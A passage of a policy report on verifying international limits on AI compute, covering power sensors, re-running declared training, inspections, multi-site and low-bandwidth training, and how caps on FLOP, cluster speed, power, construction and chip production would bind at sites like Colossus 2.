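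Baker and colleagues say that no one has yet solved the problem of confirming from such samples that a cluster ran only what its owner declared. Work on the device itself is further along. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway that both sides could trust to capture a cluster's traffic for later checking.

### Power sensors and re-running

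Sensors attached to chips or racks can record power, temperature or electromagnetic signals. These readings can show that the chips did more than the declared work, without revealing the code or data. The declared jobs may have taken suspiciously long, the chips may have drawn more power than those jobs needed, or the detailed pattern of the readings may not match those jobs.

The verifier would combine these readings with spot checks, re-running parts of the declared work to see if they give the declared results. That requires the owner's code, data and weights, which are its most valuable secrets, so Baker and colleagues suggest re-running the work in a small "trusted cluster". The verifier would supply and operate the computers, while the owner would guard the room and release only the agreed result, which could be just a pass or fail.

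The sensors could be simple, and owners could add them to existing chips. Interpreting the readings is the difficult part, and several papers from autumn 2026 address it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) applies a statistical test to readings taken from a facility's power meter 20 times a second. In its basic set-up, the main workload uses 90 percent of the power, and training and fine-tuning use 5 percent each. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current drawn by individual Nvidia H200 chips, sampled 10 million times a second. Some of the recordings contain training hidden inside declared inference, which is how an operator would try to cheat.

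A state that wanted to deceive could also disguise the pattern, for example by adding pointless calculations. Scher and Thiergart think this kind of classification would probably be difficult against such a state. They think it would be more feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code, because it could then record what each declared job looks like on the real machines.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

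The other three layers depend on people, and governments could start using them with little preparation. A whistleblower program would let employees see some of what their employer had declared and privately report anything false. The employer would have to let staff meet the verifier regularly and in person, since otherwise it could silence them. Anonymity and financial rewards would help.

In interviews, the verifier questions staff who have not volunteered information and looks for inconsistencies. The answers could reveal company secrets, so the two sides would agree on a narrow list of questions beforehand. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

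National intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept communications and break into computers without the other side's permission. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from them. But an agency may refuse to show its evidence, and other countries may not believe the evidence even if they see it.

It is unclear how far verification can rely on people to reveal what the chips are used for. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues consider this uncertain because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, which would be a lot of people to keep quiet. But a government could use a small, carefully chosen team under surveillance, and fewer people will be needed as AI does more of the research.

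### What governments could do immediately

Scher and Thiergart put more weight on physical access. Inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centers to count chips and install cameras. This would show whether the chips stay where they are, but not what they compute. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running declared work.

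Inspectors could also divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and the inspectors would not have to see any code. Each group could still send text to customers, but the groups could not efficiently exchange the gradients needed to train one model together.

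How well this works depends on the compute limit. Under the assumptions used earlier for DeepSeek-R1, 128 H100s would need about 250 years to perform 10^27 FLOP, the cap in *A Narrow Path*, but they could reach the MIRI draft's 10^24 in three months without help from other groups. Reinforcement learning complicates this further, because a group that only produces attempts also sends out only text. The connection would have to be slow enough to delay the updated weights coming back in.

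If inspectors cannot establish what some chips are doing, the owner can switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten take this option from the MIRI draft, in which inspectors would continuously check that such chips stay off. Shutdown is the fallback for every other method because confirming that a chip is off is much easier than confirming that it is doing permitted work.

### One training run from declaration to confirmation

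Suppose a company wants to train a model on 10,000 H100e for 30 days, or about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the rules allow a run of this size if the model passes certain safety tests. The company has already declared the cluster, and inspectors have compared the number of chips with sales records and installed cameras and power sensors.

Before the training run, the company declares its code, training data and starting weights. It keeps the files encrypted on its own machines and gives the verifier only a fingerprint of each, a short string that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. During training, the company saves a snapshot of the weights at regular intervals and gives the verifier a fingerprint of each snapshot too.

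As in Shavit's scheme, the verifier then re-runs a random sample of the intervals, here in the trusted cluster, and compares each result with the next snapshot. The two should match closely but perhaps not exactly, because chips do not always add numbers in the same order. Re-running 1 percent of the work would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100e about three days.

This check is much more likely to catch faked work when the intervals are short. If the company faked 1 percent of 1,000 intervals, a verifier that re-ran ten of them would have about a 10 percent chance of hitting a fake. If the company saved 100,000 snapshots and faked the same share of intervals, the verifier could re-run 1,000 of the shorter intervals with the same amount of computing and would almost certainly find a fake. However, the company would have to store about 100 times as many snapshots.

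A company might fake part of a run to account for chips that were busy with something else. It could try to construct snapshots that pass the re-run without doing the training. Researchers have proposed extra tests to catch such forgeries, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which would be enough.

Next, the verifier checks how the chips' time was used. The cluster had 7.2 million chip-hours available. If the declared run took 6.9 million and recorded maintenance another 200,000, the chips could have performed at most about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP in the remaining 100,000, which may or may not matter depending on the cap.

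Finally, the verifier runs the safety tests on the finished model inside the trusted cluster, and only the results leave it. If the verifier finds a discrepancy, it can ask for an explanation, investigate that part of the run, or demand that the cluster pause, and penalties would come later.

### What changes at a gigawatt site

Large sites make some of this easier. Five teams of inspectors could cover the five largest sites, and an operator that refused to cooperate could lose power to the whole campus at once. Declaring such a site also reveals little, since its location is already public. Even during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

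Installing the equipment would still be a big job. Abilene has eight buildings with about 50,000 chips each, so putting a sensor on every chip would take about 400,000 sensors. If each rack holds 72 chips, one sensor per rack would take fewer than 6,000, but Baker and colleagues warn that fewer sensors mean larger errors.

The errors are a bigger problem than the installation, because a small percentage of a huge site's compute is still a lot. The table shows how much work could go unnoticed if the verifier could account for a site's compute only to within 10 percent.

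| Site | Maximum work in 30 days | 10 percent of that |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100,000 H100e | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Colossus 2 (1,475,000 H100e) | 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP |

Even the smallest of these gaps is above the MIRI draft's cap. At Colossus 2, the gap would reach 10^27 FLOP in less than three months. These are worst cases, since random errors on individual sensors mostly cancel out across a large site. A cheater would have to exploit a consistent error, such as a wrong assumption about how efficiently the declared code runs. It would also have to keep the staff who ran about 125 MW of secret work from talking.

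To re-run 1 percent of Colossus 2's computation, the verifier would need a trusted cluster of almost 15,000 H100e working continuously. That cluster would be large enough to train dangerous models, so someone would have to monitor it too.

Colossus 2 is a shared site, so inspectors there would be handling the secrets of three companies, two of which compete directly. If they found a violation, they would also have to decide whether the tenant or the owner was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers to report violations, so that a provider that stayed silent would be presumed complicit. It would be simpler to give each tenant separate buildings and meters, or to keep training and inference in different halls, but owners would then have less freedom to move chips to their most profitable use.

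### Trials in 2026

Researchers have started testing these tools on real machines, though at a very small scale. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project on 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The system checks where the chips are, whether their activity matches a signed description of the job, and which model they have loaded. A security processor on each server starts before everything else and signs the power readings. A special network card limits and records the traffic.

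The institute's team will try to defeat the system with attacks such as faking power readings and opening hidden network routes. Lucid Computing will not see the attack plan beforehand, and the partners have agreed to publish the results even if they are bad. One target is to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10 percent, the margin used in the table above. The company says that the system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody knows how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

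Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a second pilot, which combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. Amodo also publishes a progress report on the field. According to Lucid Computing, the report finds significant progress on the algorithms but rates the security of the servers used for re-running, the installation of taps, and physical security as not on track.

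Interest in verification is growing. A workshop on it in May drew more than 100 researchers and engineers (FAR.AI, *AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026), and in July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support verification tools (tomsmilton, *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*). But according to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), US policymakers want to check chips largely to find out where they are and stop smuggling to China. Knowing chips' locations would help with an inventory but would not show what any chip is used for.

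Developers of these tools also have to choose which claim to make verifiable first. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) reports growing interest in showing that chips only run permitted models. This is arguably easier than checking that training stays within agreed limits, and it would be enough for a complete pause on training. Lui warns against putting most of the effort into this approach, because allowing some training to continue would require checks on the training itself. Inference checks could also miss reinforcement learning. A permitted model that produces attempts for someone else's training run would pass, and the verifier would notice only when the updated weights appeared on a monitored chip.

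### Time and money

In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test a secure processor in less than two years and then add it to existing AI chips. The processor would sit beside the AI chip, save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips it can communicate with. They expected the vast majority of the other methods to need years of research. Two years later, the pilots on 16 H100s and a single rack of H200s suggest that progress has been slower than the technology's supporters hoped.

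Little money has gone into devices for checking what chips are used for. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for research on such devices in 2024, an amount that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend in under three minutes at their third-quarter 2026 rate. Baker and colleagues expected another $2 million to $10 million for hardware-based mechanisms in 2025.

Replacing insecure chips would cost far more than the research. Baker and colleagues put the price of 4 million H100s at $120 billion, and those chips would supply only about a fifth of the compute that chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. Ordinary growth in chip sales could instead supply much of the secure compute. If every chip sold in 2025 had included a trustworthy security feature, two-thirds of all AI compute would have had it by December. This is a reason to settle the feature's design early, because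 an agreement that stopped chip production would also stop secure chips from replacing insecure ones.

The cost of monitoring also affects how long an agreement can last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI development but can cheat in secret. Each country keeps to the deal as long as its gains from cooperating at least match the cost of the monitoring needed to deter cheating. As the stock of compute grows, a secret project can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, so the monitoring has to improve. In Gan's simulations, halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going until month 31.8.

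Until the tools are ready, governments would have to rely on cruder methods. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stay off. That fits what specialists say about readiness. Better verification would let owners turn the chips back on for permitted work, which would make a pause much easier to accept.

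## Training one model across several sites

Most of the checks in the previous section apply to individual data centers, but a training run can span several sites. Microsoft and Google have built networks that can be used to train one model across distant campuses. A regulator who assessed each campus separately would underestimate the size of the cluster.

### Why chips that train together usually sit together

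The chips in a pretraining run have to exchange gradients constantly so they can all update the model at the same time. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that if any part of this exchange is slow, the rest of the chips sit idle.

Distance adds delay because a signal in optical fiber takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer. It crosses a 200-meter building in one microsecond but takes more than 5,000 to go 700 miles. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the speed of light as a key bottleneck and explains how the company packs chips together at its Fairwater data centers. Each rack holds up to 72 chips and draws about 140 kW, and the buildings have two stories to shorten the cables between racks.

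How much the delay matters depends on how the developer divides the work. Chips that split a single calculation, or that each handle a few layers of the network, have to exchange intermediate results many times for every batch of data, so they need to be close together. But in data parallelism, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch, so the groups only need to combine their gradients once per batch. Developers can therefore put the groups in different buildings, or even different states, if the connection is fast enough.

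### Why companies join campuses anyway

The main reason to train one model across several sites is power. Microsoft says the availability of land and power made it necessary to spread the work to a second Fairwater site. Koley and Singh (2026) write in *How we evolved Google’s global and data center networks* that electricity is far harder to move than data, so Google builds near energy sources and uses its network to pool the computing power of several campuses.

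Utilities have their own reasons to prefer several medium-sized sites, according to Epoch AI's late-2025 study *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* If an AI company went bankrupt, a utility could more easily find new customers for a few hundred megawatts than for 10 GW. Large clusters can also make demand swing by hundreds of megawatts, which strains the local grid. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some locations could readily supply 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work".

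### What Microsoft and Google have disclosed

Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had connected its new Fairwater site near Atlanta to the one in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the two sites roughly 700 miles apart. The network uses 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, some new and some that Microsoft bought years earlier. Microsoft says the network is meant to let sites in different states train one model together, in weeks instead of months, for users including OpenAI and its own superintelligence team.

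The announcement partly described future operations. Microsoft named no model it had trained across the two sites, and Epoch AI dates the start of operations in Wisconsin to April 2026, five months after the announcement.

Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, say that Google can connect 134,000 TPUs in one data center and more than a million across several sites into one training cluster. Google has disclosed little about particular sites, and the best evidence on which ones these might be is SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* (2024). It reported that Google was upgrading the fiber between campuses in Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion, about 15 miles from each other, and Lincoln, about 50 miles away. It predicted that the four would form a gigawatt-scale training cluster by 2026.

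Epoch AI's entries for the individual sites show how large the two groups are. The entries cover *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, *Google Papillion*, *Google Council Bluffs (East)*, *Google Lincoln* and Omaha, and Epoch AI last updated them between July and October 2026.

| Site | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e |
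| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 MW | 446,000 H100e |
| **Both Microsoft sites** | **1,005 MW** | **1,215,000 H100e** |
| Council Bluffs (East) | 237 MW | 339,000 H100e |
| Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 H100e |
| Lincoln | 141 MW | 198,000 H100e |
| Papillion | 237 MW | 101,000 H100e |
| **All four Google sites** | **852 MW** | **837,000 H100e** |

With a typical allowance for cooling and other overhead, the four Google sites come to about 1 GW of facility power, as SemiAnalysis predicted. Each has less than half the computing capacity of the fifth-largest site in the world. Together, they would rank third, behind Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene. The two Microsoft sites together would rank second.

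These totals are upper limits on what Google and Microsoft could devote to a single training run at these sites, since some of the chips are probably serving customers. But Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* reports that Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses.

### A 10 GW run over 23 sites

In late 2025, Epoch AI studied whether a company could train a model using 10 GW of power spread across many sites. It picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and imagined a data center next to each one, all joined by a ring of fiber about 4,800 km long. The sites would hold 3.7 million Nvidia chips, equal to more than 9 million H100e, and could complete a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. That is 100 times the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest run at the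 time.

The study then calculated whether the sites could exchange gradients quickly enough. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion weights and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Epoch AI estimated that batches larger than about 1.1 billion tokens would bring sharply diminishing returns, so the run needs around 1.8 million batches. To finish in 100 days, the sites must process each batch in less than five seconds. To keep the slowdown to 5 percent, they must combine all the gradients in under a quarter of a second.

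Each gradient has one 16-bit number for every weight, so every link in the ring has to carry about 1.15 petabits per batch (a petabit is a million billion bits). At 6 petabits per second, sending this takes about 190 milliseconds, and the signal's travel time adds 24, for a total just inside the limit. The run would take at most five days longer than on a single campus, and probably less, because the sites could start sending some gradients while still calculating the rest.

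Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for switches. The data centers would cost about $90 billion and the racks of chips another $150 billion, so the network would add less than 1 percent to the total cost.

A link of 6 petabits per second has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a network designed to carry 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions. The distance also has a precedent, since Nvidia tested a similar method in May 2025 by training a model with 340 billion weights in two data centers 1,000 km apart.

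The cost estimate is less convincing. It uses a typical price for burying fiber and leaves out permitting across many states, which Epoch AI expects to be complex. SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, said in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. That network may carry much more than training traffic, but the $410 million estimate still looks low. Even at $10 billion, the network would cost only about 4 percent as much as the buildings and chips.

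Epoch AI concluded that a shortage of power in any one place is unlikely to slow AI development much. It still expected companies to prefer large single campuses, which are simpler to run and have fewer connections that can fail, and to spread out mainly when they wanted more than 10 GW. Companies have kept building bigger campuses, but Microsoft also connected its Fairwater sites long before it needed 10 GW, and it is still expanding the one in Wisconsin.

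The study tested pretraining because it is the hardest kind of training to split across sites. Reinforcement learning is easier to split because the chips that produce attempts at a task do not need to exchange gradients with each other.

### Training with less communication

Researchers have also found ways to train a model over much slower connections. The best-known method, DiLoCo, came from Google DeepMind in 2023. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps without contacting the others. The groups then compare how far their weights have moved, and the average movement becomes the update to the shared model:

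Average movement = mean over all groups of (weights at the last exchange − weights now)

Groups that exchange updates every 100 steps send about a hundredth as much data as groups that do so at every step. The original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Developers can reduce the data further by sending only the largest changes and rounding them to fewer bits. The chips store what they leave out and add it to a later update.

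Despite the savings, training uses compute less efficiently as the number of groups grows. Going from one group to eight has about the same effect on the model as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as an ordinary one to get the same result.

Large companies are interested in these methods partly because they make training more reliable. In an ordinary run, one broken chip can hold up all the others. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) presents a version that splits the chips into groups, so that when one group fails the others keep training. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, the cluster spent 40 percent of its time on useful work with a single group and 86 percent with 16. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a real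 test in which a model with 12 billion weights was trained across four US regions, over links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and did as well on standard benchmarks as one trained in a single data center.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published pretraining run over the public internet. Participants, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, together trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. They exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed each update by a factor of more than 146. The model scored about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023.

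Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, by the common estimate of six FLOP per weight per token. Grok 4 took about a thousand times as much, and the gap has probably widened with newer models. The compute used for training over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, mainly because small projects would struggle to assemble enough chips, while frontier developers can afford to build data centers that train models more efficiently. It does not consider bandwidth the main obstacle.

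Low-bandwidth training nevertheless makes a rule keyed only to the size of a cluster harder to maintain.

### What a rule should count

Large campuses are just as visible when they are linked. Each site in Epoch AI's 10 GW design would draw at least about 300 MW, some 30 times the level below which satellite detection becomes unreliable. Digging thousands of kilometers of trench for the fiber would also leave permit records. Not every connection would appear in those records, however, because some can reuse old cables, as Microsoft has done.

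Training across several sites makes it harder to count a run's total compute. Suppose a law prohibits training runs above 10^27 FLOP, the limit in *A Narrow Path*, and a company trains a model with 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP on both Fairwater sites. On the assumptions used earlier for DeepSeek-R1, this would take about two weeks. If the company divided the work in proportion to the sites' capacity, Atlanta would perform 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP and Wisconsin 5.5 × 10^26. A regulator who checked each site separately would find that neither exceeded the limit. A limit on power has the same weakness. A cap of 500 MW of IT power per campus would not affect any of Google's four sites, although together they have 852 MW. Counting by building would miss even more. Companies have spread their capacity across sites for ordinary commercial reasons, so the undercount would occur even if everyone reported honestly.

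Treating all connected sites as one cluster would be too broad. Microsoft's network also reaches its older supercomputers and the rest of its cloud, so nearly all of the company's chips would count as a single cluster, including those that never train anything together.

A limit on the total number of chips each owner has would avoid the need to define a site, and a regulator could check it against chip sales. But it would count chips used only to serve customers, and it would miss a training run that used chips from several owners, such as Anthropic's various suppliers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists training across several cloud providers at once as a use of Decoupled DiLoCo.

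A limit on the total compute used in a training run fits the danger best. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that an agreement has to monitor every combination of chips that could together exceed its threshold, wherever the chips are. The developer would have to declare every site used in a run, whoever owned it, and the verifier would add up the compute. The verifier could still use an owner's total compute to check that the declarations were complete.

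Verifiers would need a way to confirm which sites belong to the same run. In ordinary data parallelism, every site has the same weights after each update, so fingerprints of the weights taken at two sites at the same step should match. Verifiers could also measure the traffic between campuses, which must pass through a limited number of cables. Meta encrypts its links between regions, so verifiers could see how much data was moving but would need the company's help to identify it.

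Responsibility for a training run would also have to extend across national borders. If OpenAI trained a model at Stargate's sites in Texas and the United Arab Emirates, neither government could calculate the total compute used from the records of the site in its own country.

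## What kinds of cap exist and how they would bind at today's scale

Governments could cap the training compute behind one model, the speed of one cluster, the power a data center draws, the construction of new sites, or the production of chips. Each cap would have a different party do the measuring and would favor different companies. Most published limits were written when the largest sites were much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site in February 2025 had 200,000 H100 equivalents, and Colossus 2 now has more than seven times that.

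### Training compute

All four plans for a halt would cap the FLOP that go into a model. The developer would measure the total, because only the developer has the full record of a run, and a verifier would check it. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a more automatic method, in which a secure processor next to each AI chip keeps a running total of the calculations behind each intermediate result and passes that total along as a "receipt". The receipts add up to the compute behind the finished model, and the hardware can halt a run at the limit. Developing this method would take several years of research. A simpler version, which gives each chip a FLOP budget through a firmware update and makes the owner apply for more, could be ready within a year but would be easier to defeat.

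Regulators also have to decide which FLOP count. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends counting only the large pretraining run, which avoids measuring a model again after every later change. This method does not account for the shift away from pretraining that *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* describes. The MIRI draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on training after pretraining. *Keep the Future Human* counts the most broadly, including every calculation that could have changed the model's output. Fine-tuning, data preparation and the training of any other model that supplied data all count, so the total for a small model distilled from a large one includes the large one's compute. Trial models that a person discards do not count. This broad count closes an obvious loophole, but a developer that bought AI-generated data would have to find out how much compute went into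 making it.

A training cap does not affect models that already exist, so it favors companies that have already trained models above the limit. They can keep selling those models, while newcomers may not build equivalents. Developers planning the largest training runs lose the most.

A lower cap affects more developers. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) puts the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $104 million, including an extra 50% for bugs and failures. At those prices, a 10^24 run costs about $1 million and a 10^27 run about $1 billion. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that cloud customers can rent enough chips for a 10^24 run at very short notice. A 10^24 FLOP cap would apply to start-ups and universities as well as the five frontier developers.

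The number of models above any fixed training compute threshold also grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP, a threshold in the EU's AI Act, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. It also considers a threshold set relative to the largest training run to date. That could suit a reporting rule, but it would not work as a cap, because the leading developer could raise it by training a bigger model.

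### Cluster speed

A speed limit applies to the hardware, whatever its owner uses it for. An inspector can check it by counting the chips and multiplying by their rated speed. But it doesn't limit how long a run lasts, so it mainly slows a prohibited run. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster with a peak speed of 10^19 FLOP/s would need about eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP, and one with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s would need about nine and a half months.

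Speed limits favor owners who can split a run among several clusters, unless the rule defines which chips belong together. The MIRI draft requires registration and monitoring of any group of chips above 16 H100e, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips form a group if they are in the same place, have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, to stop cheats from training over the internet on many small, unregistered groups. In MIRI's simulations, the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of cheating that way.

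| Plan | Prohibited training run | Licensed or monitored run | Prohibited speed | Licensed or monitored speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | None | 16 H100e (1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) |
| Compute Pause Button | 10^25 FLOP (an example) | None given | None given | 10^20 FLOP/s (an example) |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s per AI system | 10^18 FLOP/s |

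The figures for *A Narrow Path* come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who also list 10^25 as a strict limit in the Pause Button proposal. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 and 10^20 as examples of levels that trigger closer scrutiny in regulatory proposals, but leave the actual threshold to a panel of experts.

The 10^20 limit in *Keep the Future Human* applies to how fast one AI system may run, and a system can consist of several connected models and other software. A data center of any size could comply by running enough separate systems. Regulators would therefore have to decide when cooperating copies of a model count as one system.

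The plans differ in how they handle number formats. An H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so a limit in plain FLOP/s allows half as many chips if the inspector uses the 8-bit speed. The MIRI draft uses the 16-bit speed and avoids the ambiguity by also stating the limit as speed multiplied by the number of bits, which is the same for an H100 in either format. *Keep the Future Human* equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, which matches their 16-bit speed, or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. A B200 is not ten times as fast as an H100 in the same format, so the B200 figure probably assumes lower precision.

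### What the caps would mean for Colossus 2

Epoch AI credits Colossus 2 with 1,475,000 H100e, measured at 8-bit precision, at which an H100 has a peak speed of 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes that developers achieve 40 percent of peak speed, a little less than the 50 percent used earlier for DeepSeek-R1. The site's useful speed is then:

1,475,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s

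| Training compute | Significance | Time on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring starts in the MIRI draft | 9 seconds |
| 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited in the MIRI draft | 14 minutes |
| 4 × 10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek-R1 | About 1 hour |
| 10^25 FLOP | Example in the Pause Button proposal | 2.4 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | US registration threshold of 2023, since withdrawn | 1 day |
| 10^27 FLOP | Prohibited in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10 days |

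These times assume that all the chips work on one run, which is unlikely at a site that three companies share. But even a tenth of Colossus 2 could pass 10^24 FLOP in under two and a half hours and 10^27 in a little over three months.

The site's peak speed is 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is 290 times the limit in *A Narrow Path* and, if one AI system used the whole site, 29 times the limit in *Keep the Future Human*. At 16-bit precision both ratios are half as large, but still far above 1.

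To comply with the speed limits, SpaceXAI could divide the site into groups with only slow connections between them. It would need at least 30 groups to keep each below 10^20 FLOP/s, and about 290 to keep each below 10^19. It could instead switch chips off, but then only about 43 MW of the site's 1,246 MW could stay on under the higher limit, and about 4 MW under the lower one.

Neither method would be enough to enforce the MIRI draft's limit on training. A group of 50,000 H100e, about the largest that the 10^20 limit allows, could perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Inspectors would have to supervise what the chips do, restrict them to much smaller groups, or keep them switched off.

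Most other large sites would face the same choice. The 99 sites Epoch AI tracks average about 160 MW of IT power each, enough for roughly 160,000 H100 equivalents even with older chips. That is above the 10^20 limit at either precision.

A simple stop to growth would leave all this capacity in place. Colossus 2 alone could perform about 3.7 × 10^28 FLOP a year, enough for 37 training runs at the 10^27 limit. *Keep the Future Human* set that limit above any model in existence when Aguirre revised the essay, but the frontier has probably passed it. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, and if frontier training has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs now use several times 10^27. A cap meant to sit just above the frontier would now force developers to train smaller models than the ones they already have.

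### Power and new construction

A power cap is the easiest kind to check, but it would restrict serving models to customers as much as training new ones. It would also favor owners of efficient chips. Each gigawatt of IT power supports about 1.2 million H100e at Colossus 2, but only about 480,000 at Huawei's Horinger campus, by Cottier and Bye's estimate. If the United States and China agreed to equal limits in gigawatts, the American side would get about two and a half times as much compute.

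Governments can cap new data center construction through permits and check compliance with satellite images of cleared land. Existing sites are exempt, so their owners gain from the scarcity, while AI developers that rent computing capacity would probably pay more. Owners could also keep increasing the capacity of existing sites by replacing old chips with better ones.

The venture capitalist Albert Wenger proposes a growth cap of this kind in *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*. The United States and China would agree on how many gigawatts of data centers each could add. Wenger argues that the next step in the race, AI that improves itself, depends on huge additions of capacity, so even a coarse limit would cause a significant delay.

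To address the problem of trust, Wenger proposes a system modeled on nuclear inspection. Under that system, states declare their nuclear sites, and inspectors account for the fissile material and can visit at short notice. For a cap on compute, states would declare data centers of a gigawatt or more, which are easier to find than enrichment plants, and inspectors would account for chips and memory instead of uranium.

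Wenger also thinks the companies would benefit. Businesses are years away from making full use of what current models can do, so each developer gets less and less from racing but cannot slow down alone. A joint limit would let revenue catch up with spending. It would also give China time to build up domestic demand and the United States time to fix its energy policy. Wenger concedes that the stock market would probably fall, but prefers a managed correction now to a worse one after more borrowing.

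The proposal is much simpler than the MIRI draft and asks companies to give up future sites instead of existing ones. Its main weakness is the assumption that self-improvement needs a lot more capacity. Wenger gives no evidence for this, and the MIRI draft takes the opposite view, that better algorithms could make up for restrictions on hardware. If existing sites are already large enough for self-improvement, a limit on new ones would not prevent it.

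The size of the allowance also matters, and Wenger does not specify it. Epoch AI estimates that 10 GW supports about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, so each additional gigawatt would add about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s at peak. At 40 percent utilization, one new 1 GW site could perform 10^27 FLOP in about two weeks.

Declaring only sites of a gigawatt or more would miss groups of smaller linked campuses like Google's. Wenger would also let other countries build more gigawatt data centers to serve their own populations. That would make it easier for them to join, but American and Chinese companies could rent the new capacity unless the agreement forbade it.

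### Chip production and registration

Production caps take effect furthest upstream, and auditors would need access to only a few factories. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the MIRI draft and the Pause Button include production caps. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could halt production completely if they had to. The MIRI draft would stop production at any plant whose output inspectors could not track.

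Registration is a milder measure. Under the Pause Button, chipmakers would report how many chips they produce, the chips' specifications and who buys them, and each chip would be tracked in a separate record after its sale. Under Plan A, the proposed US–China deal, the two governments would order factories to ship only to licensed customers and would send auditors to check compliance, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the plan.

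A production cap favors companies that already own chips. It has to count computing capacity, because manufacturers could get around a limit on the number of chips by making each one faster. A country that wanted to escape the cap would need its own factory, and Epoch AI estimates that building one from scratch takes four to five years.

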